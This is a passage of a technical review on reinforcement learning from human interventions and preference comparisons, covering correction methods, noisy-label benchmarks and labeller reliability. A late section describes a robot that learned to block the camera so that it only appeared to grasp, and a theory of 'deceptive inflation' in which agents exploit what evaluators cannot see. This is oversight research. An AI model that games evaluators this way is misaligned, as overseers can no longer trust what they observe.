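Here V is the reference value, k is the window length and δ is the smallest acceptable improvement. They tried windows of 1 to 32 steps and chose one setting for all people and tasks. When this supervisor takes over, the corrections come from a half-trained policy that succeeds in 50 to 70 per cent of attempts.

They tested how well three models predicted interventions in human data that they had held back. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that really happened, and recall is the share of real interventions that the model predicted:

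| Model of the supervisor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over when progress stalls | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Takes over after a single bad action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Takes over at random, as often as people did | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The progress-based model is the best of the three, but it still predicts interventions poorly. If people intervened at 84 of 1,000 steps, it would correctly predict 51 of those interventions but also predict about 240 that did not happen. People evidently respond to much that the model leaves out, or respond at rather different times than it predicts.

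A simulated supervisor can still be useful if it shows which learning method works best with people. The researchers ranked the six methods by final success rate in their trials with four people. The progress-based supervisor produced the same ranking, while the other two simulated supervisors did not. This match is encouraging, but HIL-SERL and RLIF learned almost nothing in the trials with people, so their order may be due to luck. Two of the six methods were also versions of Q-OIL itself.

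The quality of the corrections also mattered. When the simulated expert always succeeded, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive, but Q-OIL did best with weaker experts.

This affects how much weight to give some earlier results. For example, PVP4Real outperformed EIL and HACO in tests with a simulated expert that judged single actions. With people, its lead might be larger, smaller or reversed. PVP's main results don't have this problem, because people supervised all of that training.

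### Following people where they agree with themselves

If corrections vary in quality, an agent needs a way to decide which ones to follow. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, base this decision on consistency. In 20 demonstrations of people using a robot arm to hang a decorative Chinese knot, they found that people picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but their actions varied a great deal in the parts that needed precision.

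Their method, SiLRI, fits a bell curve to the human actions in each state and limits how far the policy may stray from its centre:

distance from the average human action ≤ c × standard deviation of human actions

where c is a constant. With c = 1, a standard deviation of 0.05 while the arm picks up the knot keeps the policy within 0.05 of the average human action. If the standard deviation rises to 0.3 while the arm hangs the knot, the policy can look for a better action up to 0.3 away. The task reward, which is 10 for success and −0.05 for every other step, then determines what counts as better.

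SiLRI enforces the limit with a weight λ, which a separate network learns for each state. The policy maximises its expected return minus λ times its distance from the average human action. Training raises λ in states where the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it, but never below zero, in states where the policy is within the limit. The agent therefore imitates humans closely in some states and hardly at all in others, and the designer doesn't have to choose the weights.

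With human operators on real robots, SiLRI reached 90 per cent success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed, a saving of 18 minutes. It also reached 100 per cent success on long tasks that other reinforcement learning methods struggled to complete.

Consistent interventions aren't necessarily good ones. Suppose half of all drivers pass a cone on the left, steering at −0.6, and half pass it on the right, at 0.6. The average is 0, which leads straight into the cone, but the standard deviation is 0.6, so SiLRI's limit is loose enough to allow either route. SiLRI copes well with this disagreement, but it would do worse with drivers who all brake too hard, because their close agreement would tighten the limit and make the agent brake too hard too.

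A single limit for each state can also be too crude. Zhao and colleagues at the robot company AgiBot, who developed BEE, examined corrections to the seven joints of a robot arm plugging in a phone charger. Their standard deviation was about three times as large for the least consistent joint as for the most consistent one. BEE therefore sets a separate limit for each direction of movement. When the researchers replaced these limits with one per state, the robot still did well at charging the phone but much worse at hanging up a packet of snacks.

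### Corrections that are safe but unhelpful

Mo and colleagues tested SiLRI and their own method, OHP-RL, on a real robot arm with human supervisors. They also included a modified PVP. Since these tasks had a reward of 1 for success, they used a label of only 0.1 and applied it only to the first step of each takeover. These were the success rates when the robot acted alone:

| Method | Pressing a bell | Pushing a ball | Moving a sandbag |
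|---|---|---|---|
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| PVP, modified | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |

The sandbag changes shape in the gripper, which makes it hard to grasp and put down. OHP-RL and SiLRI did about twice as well as the modified PVP on this task, but this is a weak test of the original PVP because the labels were so small and on so few steps.

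Mo and colleagues then had the supervisors only move the arm away from danger, instead of moving it close to the path it should follow. OHP-RL's success rate with the sandbag fell from 68 to 52 per cent, while SiLRI's fell from 66 to 30 per cent. A supervisor who always moves the arm to safety may be very consistent, in which case SiLRI would copy that movement.

OHP-RL is less exposed to this problem because it compares the Q values of the human action and the agent's current action, and follows the person less closely if the human action is no better. This comparison depends on accurate Q values, which an agent doesn't have at the start of training. Mo and colleagues report one success rate for each version, so some of the gap may also come from luck in training.

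### Taking credit away from mistakes

Even a perfect correction can mislead an agent that learns from a task reward, because if the task then succeeds, the agent can give credit to the mistake that made the correction necessary. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), by Liu, Liu and colleagues, presents PACT, a method that reduces this undeserved credit.

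PACT first has to find the mistake. It uses 20 demonstrations to train a network to estimate progress, labelling the first frame of each demonstration 0, the middle frame 0.5 and the last frame 1. After an attempt with a takeover, PACT looks for a point before the takeover where estimated progress starts to fall. It marks the steps from there until progress recovers or the person takes over.

It then compares two Q values at the moment of takeover:

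A = max[Q(agent's action) − Q(person's action), 0]

Suppose the agent's action has a Q value of 0.7 and the person's has 0.5. The person has rejected the action that the Q network prefers, so A is 0.2. PACT subtracts the full 0.2 from the TD target of the last marked step, and less from the targets of earlier marked steps because they are less likely to have caused the trouble. If the Q network already prefers the person's action, A is 0 and the targets don't change.

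The policy also learns directly from each takeover, through a loss that pulls it towards the person's action and pushes it away from the agent's. Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real robot arm and human operators:

| Average over five tasks | HIL-SERL | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| Steps under human control | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Training time | 81 minutes | 63 minutes |

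The largest gain was in the hardest task, an assembly task, where success rose from 10 to 62.5 per cent. However, PACT corrects only the credit for what happened before a takeover. At the takeover, it assumes the person's action is better than the agent's. If the person's action is worse and the Q network ranks the two correctly, PACT lowers correct values. Its progress labels also assume that demonstrations advance smoothly and almost optimally, but the demonstrations in *Q-OIL* had an average score of 1.91.

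### The awkward start of a takeover

A person who takes over a humanoid robot has to control its body, arms and fingers at once, with little or no sense of touch. In *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, one person watches the robot and another takes control using a motion-capture suit and a headset. The robot pauses while the operator copies its pose. Even so, skilled operators often hesitate at first, pull back their hands or need time to adjust. Slow reactions cannot fully explain this, because the robot waits until the operator is ready.

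Training the robot to copy these corrections with HG-DAgger made it do worse on both test tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations. The robot also often hesitated, as the operators had.

ROVE divides each attempt with a takeover into the robot's own actions, the operator's adjustment period and the recovery. Each ordinary step has a reward of −1, so faster completion has a higher value. The last adjustment step has a reward of −500, the same as for a failed attempt. If the adjustment lasts 20 steps and the recovery another 80, the return is about −600 at the start of the takeover and about −80 at the start of the recovery. The robot's mistake and the operator's hesitation both come before the penalty, so both have low values.

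A network learns the value of each state from these rewards, giving extra weight to good outcomes. The loss multiplies the squared error by τ if the observed outcome is better than the current estimate and by 1 − τ if it is worse. If half the attempts from some state return −100 and half return −300, ordinary training gives a value of −200. With τ = 0.9, the value is −120, which is closer to what a good recovery can achieve. The network also learns from videos of people doing the tasks with their own hands.

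The program then labels the robot's and operators' actions according to whether they led to more progress than expected, and trains the policy on these labels, much as RECAP does. Unlike RECAP, which labels every correction as good, ROVE can label a clumsy one as bad. Over three rounds of training on a real robot, the success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent at wiping a whiteboard and from 57 to 87 per cent at putting bread in a toaster. A person or rule must still decide where each adjustment period ends, and a late boundary would penalise part of a good recovery.

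### Two imperfect signals

A hand-written reward may be no more reliable than a person's corrections. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, assume that both contain mistakes and hope that the mistakes mostly occur in different places. Their method, ICoPro, uses passive involvement. A person looks at short recordings of the agent, picks a step and names a better action. In the experiments, people or simulated labellers corrected at most 1 per cent of the steps.

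The agent learns from the reward by TD learning and from each correction through a margin loss:

loss = max over all actions a of [Q(s, a) + margin] − Q(s, a_h)

where the margin is 0 for the corrected action a_h itself. If the corrected action has a Q value of 0.5, the best alternative has 0.6 and the margin is 0.1, the loss is 0.2. It reaches zero once the corrected action leads every other action by at least 0.1. Unlike PVP's labels, this loss sets only the order of the actions and the gap between them, so the reward can still determine how large the values are.

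Jiang and colleagues adapted PVP to their setting and tested it on seven Atari games with simulated labellers. In the larger-budget tests, it scored far below ICoPro in most games, and adding the game's reward made it worse in some of them. They attribute this to PVP's fixed labels, which cannot adjust to rewards of different sizes. This supports the idea that scale contributed to PVP's poor results in MetaDrive when it also used a reward, although the labellers here corrected actions afterwards instead of taking over control.

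ICoPro also tolerated bad advice. Its performance held up well when random actions replaced up to a quarter of the simulated labeller's corrections. When half the corrections were random, the agent did significantly better than its labeller.

In a small test with real people, fewer than 500 corrections per task were enough to teach behaviour that the reward did not describe. In the submarine game Seaquest, the reward does not properly credit rescuing divers. An agent trained on both human corrections and the reward rescued 3.2 divers per game, compared with 2.1 for an agent that only cloned the corrections. In a highway simulator, the crash rate was 22 per cent for the agent trained on both and 41 per cent for the agent that only cloned the corrections.

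### Late, tired and distracted supervisors

None of these methods helps if the person steps in too late or not at all. PVP makes no explicit allowance for reaction time, and under the formula for unwanted actions, even a short delay can raise the limit considerably. Knox and Stone assumed that nobody can react in less than 0.2 seconds, which is two steps in a simulator that runs at ten steps a second. If the car gets into trouble once every 100 steps and keeps acting badly until the person takes over, this delay alone makes κ at least 0.02 and the limit at least 2, which is more than the 1.74 in the earlier example. A half-second delay raises that minimum to 5.

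Zhu and colleagues found in their humanoid simulation that late corrections also teach the agent less, so a forecast display like PPL's could help in both ways.

There is less evidence on fatigue. Peng and colleagues removed random actions because they made the driving jittery, and their questionnaire lists unexpected behaviour and having to repeat the same lesson as other possible causes of tiredness. But the study could not show what happens when people get tired, because each session lasted an hour at most and participants then rested for at least three hours. This schedule probably kept their error rates low.

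Attention may matter most towards the end of training. If the intervention rate falls from 0.37 to 0.05 while κ stays at 0.01 and ε at 0.02, human errors during interventions contribute only 0.001 to the rate of unwanted actions. Missed interventions then account for ten out of every 11 unwanted actions. The supervisor has very little to do by this stage except watch, and a person whose mind wanders could easily miss more than one mistake in 100 steps.

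## How reliable are human comparisons and ratings?

People who compare clips after a drive don't need quick reactions, but their answers can still be wrong. Some mistakes are random, such as pressing the wrong key, and with enough answers the correct ones outnumber them. But more answers from the same person only reinforce a systematic bias. For example, someone who always judges a clip by its last second may prefer a car that speeds and then stops neatly to one that drives well throughout. Even a sensible judgment can be wrong if the clip leaves out something important, such as a cyclist hidden behind the car.

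### Scripted teachers with human faults

Random error is the easiest of these to study, because a script can produce it in any amount. PEBBLE's developers created a benchmark for this purpose. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, start with a scripted teacher that knows the true reward r and give it one human fault at a time. The teacher answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, but with βS in place of each clip's total R, where

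S = Σ γᴴ⁻ᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

H is the number of steps in a clip and t is the step number. A high β makes the teacher pick the clip with the higher total almost every time, and a β of 0 makes it choose at random. The discount γ is applied backwards from the end of the clip, so a γ below 1 makes the teacher give less weight to earlier steps.

| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher true total |
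| Mistake | Reverses 10% of its answers at random |
| Stochastic | Uses β = 1, so it errs most often when the totals are close |
| Myopic | Uses γ = 0.9, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips have low totals |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal if their totals are close |

Wrong answers from the mistake and stochastic teachers often seriously harmed both PEBBLE and Preference PPO. Skipped queries and ties did not, and on the task with a four-legged robot they even worked better than perfect answers, perhaps because a perfect teacher has to pick a winner even when the difference is trivial.

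B-Pref includes only one rate of mistakes. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, tested PEBBLE at higher rates with the same number of answers. The walking scores are out of 1,000, and the error-free results come from a separate test:

| Task | No mistakes | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs | 877 | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Walking on four legs | 620 | 292 | 171 | 125 |
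| Pressing a button | 100% | 93% | 22% | 18% |
| Hammering | 37% | 37% | 20% | 16% |

Methods designed to need fewer answers than PEBBLE were more sensitive to wrong answers. Averaged over five error rates up to 30 per cent, PEBBLE scored 692 at walking on two legs, compared with 537 for MRN and 211 for SURF. SURF treats its reward model's confident predictions as extra answers, which probably increases the effect of wrong answers.

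### How a 10 per cent error rate distorts the reward

Suppose a teacher compares a clip of smooth driving with one in which the car brakes late, and the smooth clip's true total is higher by 1. The teacher also compares the smooth clip with one in which the car hits a parked van, where the gap is 6. If p is the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing the smooth clip, and the teacher then reverses 10 per cent of all answers, the share of answers in favour of the smooth clip is

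share = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

The reward model makes no allowance for reversed answers, so with enough data it settles on the gap that predicts this share:

fitted gap = log[share / (1 − share)]

| True gap | Share without mistakes | Share with 10% mistakes | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (late braking) | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 86.2% | 1.83 |
| 6 (hitting the van) | 99.8% | 89.8% | 2.18 |
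| Unlimited | 100% | 90% | 2.20 |

The fitted reward still ranks the outcomes correctly, but the mistakes shrink large gaps much more than small ones. The penalty for a crash should be six times the penalty for late braking, but in the fitted reward it is only 2.8 times as large. An agent trained on this reward would choose crashing once over braking late three times.

In a small sample, a single wrong answer can also distort the reward model. If the model already has the correct gap of 6, one wrong answer about the crash produces a gradient about 400 times as large as one right answer does. A neural network may fit that wrong answer by assigning reward to an incidental detail of the clip.

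Christiano and colleagues assumed that 5 per cent of answers were wrong, on the basis that one answer in ten was random and a random answer is right half the time. If the assumed rate is correct, the model can recover the true differences in reward. Lee and colleagues tried a related correction called label smoothing, which replaces each label of 1 with 0.95 and each 0 with 0.05. It made little difference when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. Label smoothing treats every label as slightly doubtful and doesn't identify the wrong ones.

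### Finding the wrong answers

RIME tries to identify them. Neural networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise exceptions, so an answer that the reward model considers very unlikely is probably a mistake. For each answer, RIME calculates

d = −log P(the clip the teacher chose)

It keeps the answer if d is below a threshold τ and reverses it if d is above 6.9, which means the model gave it a probability below one in a thousand. It leaves out the answers in between. The threshold is

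τ = −log ρ + ρ/2 + βs

where ρ is the largest loss among the answers the program used in the last update, and s is the standard deviation of d. The first two terms come from a short argument. If every correct answer has a loss of at most ρ, the model gives each correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ). The reverse answer then has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ), so its loss is at least −log(1 − e^(−ρ)), or roughly −log ρ + ρ/2. The last term adds tolerance for new kinds of behaviour. Its weight β falls from 3 to 1 during training.

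In the earlier example of the car behind the bus, an answer favouring late braking had a loss of 1.31. With ρ = 0.5 and s = 0.3, the threshold is 1.84 early in training and 1.24 later, so RIME would use this answer at first and then drop it.

RIME also trains the reward model during PEBBLE's exploration period to predict the exploration reward. The model therefore doesn't start from random values, and the agent can keep its Q network when the comparisons begin. These were the results with 30 per cent mistakes and twice as many answers as before:

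| Version | Walking on two legs | Pressing a button |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 22% |
| RIME | 741 | 80% |
| RIME without the early training of the reward model | 457 | 65% |
| RIME without dropping doubtful answers | 492 | 35% |
| RIME without reversing answers | 693 | 51% |

Without the extra answers, RIME did no better than PEBBLE at walking on four legs or hammering when 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. It failed at running with 40 per cent wrong and at walking on two legs with 45 per cent wrong, even with ten times as many answers.

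The filter would probably also drop a person's correct but surprising answer about a rare danger, a flaw that tests with random mistakes cannot reveal. On the button task, τ settled at 0.71, which corresponds to a probability of 49 per cent. By then, the program was dropping almost every answer that contradicted the reward model.

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) describes a method that learns what the preferred clips have in common and rewards behaviour that resembles them, instead of judging answers one by one. In tests where agents learned from fixed recordings, it was more stable than competing methods at several error rates.

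Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly across comparisons. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers teachers who make more errors when two clips look alike. Such errors are hard for RIME to detect. If the clips' predicted returns differ by 0.2, a wrong answer has a loss of 0.80 and a right one 0.60, so no loss threshold separates them well.

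### When people judge something other than total reward

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people add up the reward in each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example in which they probably don't. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total, because only the scrape lowers the reward, but most people would probably prefer the second.

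The paper proposes that people judge how good the decisions were. It measures this by regret, which in a predictable environment is

regret = V(start) − [reward in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the best return still possible from a state. Suppose a scrape costs 1 and a crash costs 10. The first car starts safely with V = 0 and ends with a crash unavoidable, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 10) = 10. The second car could not have avoided the scrape, so its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. This is close to MacGlashan and colleagues' idea that a rating reflects an action's advantage. A reward model that assumes people add up rewards would have to explain their choice by giving the scrape a higher reward than the drive towards the wall.

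Instead of changing a preference model to fit people's judgements, researchers can train people to judge as the model assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested this by training people to judge clips by regret or by total reward. Both kinds of training moved their answers towards the intended rule. Training in regret led to near-optimal agent behaviour more often than no such training, but training in total reward gave comparatively poor results. The instructions labellers receive can therefore affect what the agent learns.

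Some biases do little damage. With the short-sighted teacher, PEBBLE scored 763 on the two-legged walking task and 623 on the four-legged one, compared with 877 and 620 with a perfect teacher. The end of a walking clip usually looks much like the beginning, so the short-sighted teacher would probably do more harm in a task where an early mistake matters.

### Real labellers compared with scripts

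Zhu and colleagues note that most robotics research on preferences replaces people with the true reward, because human answers are expensive. One of the clearest recent comparisons is in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the same method learned from scripted and human answers about fixed recordings. The robot-arm labels came from four people with no background in robotics. Walking and hopping scores use a scale on which 100 is expert level:

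| Task | Scripted teacher | Human teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Hopping | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walking, recordings from a training run | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walking, recordings that include an expert | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Four robot-arm tasks, average success | 67.6% | 67.2% |

Feedback from people was about as useful as feedback from the script when the goal was easy to see, such as an open door. For walking, the true reward may include things that people cannot see, so Christiano and colleagues removed a penalty for large joint torques from their tasks.

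Human answers can also differ greatly from the reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) examined human comparisons of a robot hand turning a pen and found that 60 per cent contradicted the true reward in one dataset and 55 per cent in another. The paper calls this noise, but random answers would contradict the reward only about half the time. The 60 per cent rate suggests that people were at least partly judging something else.

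Cheng and colleagues got a similar result when five students with no knowledge of robotics taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip. Nearly 40 per cent of the students' answers disagreed with a reward function written by experts. RIME still learned to do repeated backflips from 100 answers and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. The students did not know which method each pair of clips came from.

That 40 per cent is probably not all error either. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced Christiano and colleagues' work, describes a backflip trained with human comparisons as much more elegant than one trained with a hand-written reward. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers could see each clip's true total on screen, but in some comparisons most of them still chose the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect.

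Results with crowdsourced labels vary. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) reports that agents trained on them can compete with agents trained on well-designed rewards. According to *PrefMoE* (2026), people hardly disagreed about clips of an arm closing a window, but disagreed more about borderline attempts to sweep an object into a hole. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that no method it tested fitted a set of crowdsourced labels well, and that choosing informative queries worked no better than choosing them at random.

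The choice of queries can matter a lot, though. In a user study with a tabletop robot, *CRED* (2026) compared three ways of choosing them. The best method learned rewards that had a median correlation of 0.97 with the reward described in the instructions, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for the other two.

### When the person sees only part of what happens

OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved of what they saw, so training reinforced the behavior. OpenAI solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

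Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of learning from human comparisons when the agent knows the full state but the person sees only part of it and guesses the rest. Training on these comparisons maximises J_obs, the average return the person believes the agent achieved, instead of the true average return J.

Suppose a real grasp is worth 10 and the robot, in plain view, succeeds in half of its attempts. Both J and J_obs are then 5. If the robot instead blocks the camera without grasping the object, and the person is 70 per cent sure that it has grasped it, J_obs is 7 and J is 0, so training favours blocking the camera. If better depth cues reduce the person's confidence to 20 per cent, J_obs for blocking the camera falls to 2 and training favours real grasping.

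In general,

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the person overestimates the return and E⁻ is the average underestimate. Suppose training finds a policy with a higher J_obs than the truly best policy but a lower J. Then it must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. Lang and colleagues call a higher E⁺ in this situation deceptive inflation, as with the robot hand. They call a lower E⁻ overjustification, which means that the agent gives up some real performance to make its good work visible. A robot might hold every object up to the camera for several seconds when it should be working quickly. Their proof assumes that a given state always looks the same to the person.

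A program that knew exactly what the person believed could account for those beliefs. In four small simulated tests, this approach produced the best policy three times, while ordinary training never did. But if two outcomes look identical to the person, the program can learn at most their average value from the person's comparisons, however many the person makes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends the theory by modelling what people believe about the relevant features of behaviour.

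None of B-Pref's teachers can make this kind of error, because they calculate their answers from the true reward. RIME would not help, since people who see the same misleading picture give consistent answers.

### How often labellers agree

Language-model developers have measured agreement more often than robotics researchers. In *TaP* (2025), human labellers who compared pairs of model answers agreed with each other nearly 80 per cent of the time, on a sample of 300. If every pair had one right answer and two people erred independently with probability e, they would agree with probability

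(1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 80 per cent would then mean that each person was wrong about 11 per cent of the time, close to B-Pref's rate.

People do not always agree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of language-model answers after three days and chose the same answer 68 per cent of the time. The figure was 74 per cent when they had first called one answer much better, and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better. Clear instructions can reduce disagreement between people. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), improving them raised the share of comparisons without disagreement among three labellers from 63 to 75 per cent.

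These figures cast doubt on modeling people as teachers who never err, but they don't give an error rate for control tasks. People may prefer different written answers because their tastes differ, whereas they can usually agree on whether a window is closed. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since everyone watching the robot hand through the same camera might have wrongly agreed that it had grasped the object.

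### When two signals are safer than one

Ratings, comparisons and interventions tend to go wrong in different ways:

| Signal | Random error | Systematic bias | What the person may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Different scores for similar behaviour | Standards that shift as the agent improves | Consequences that come after the rating |
| Comparison | The wrong choice between similar clips | Judging by the ending or by appearance | Anything outside the clip or hidden from the camera |
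| Intervention | Clumsy or late control | Habits, such as always braking hard | Danger that develops too quickly or out of sight |

Simulated teachers need different kinds of errors for different types of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) shifts ratings up or down by random amounts and adds random variation to the actions in demonstrations, because reversing a label would not resemble a clumsy demonstration.

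*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons rule out more incorrect reward functions than corrections do, because a person can compare any two attempts, while a correction compares only attempts that start from the same state. But the proof assumes error-free feedback, and a real person answers only a small fraction of the possible comparisons.

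A second type of feedback helps most when its errors have different causes from those of the first. Suppose a person's interventions and later comparisons are each wrong about 10 per cent of the agent's choices, independently of each other. The two agree in 82 per cent of cases, and only 1.2 per cent of those cases are wrong. Someone can then review the 18 per cent in which they conflict.

A second source of feedback adds little if its errors have the same cause as the first's. A driver who likes to brake hard may also prefer clips with hard braking, and a second evaluator who watches the same video of the robot hand can be misled in the same way. A force sensor in the gripper would be a better check because it still works when the camera is blocked.
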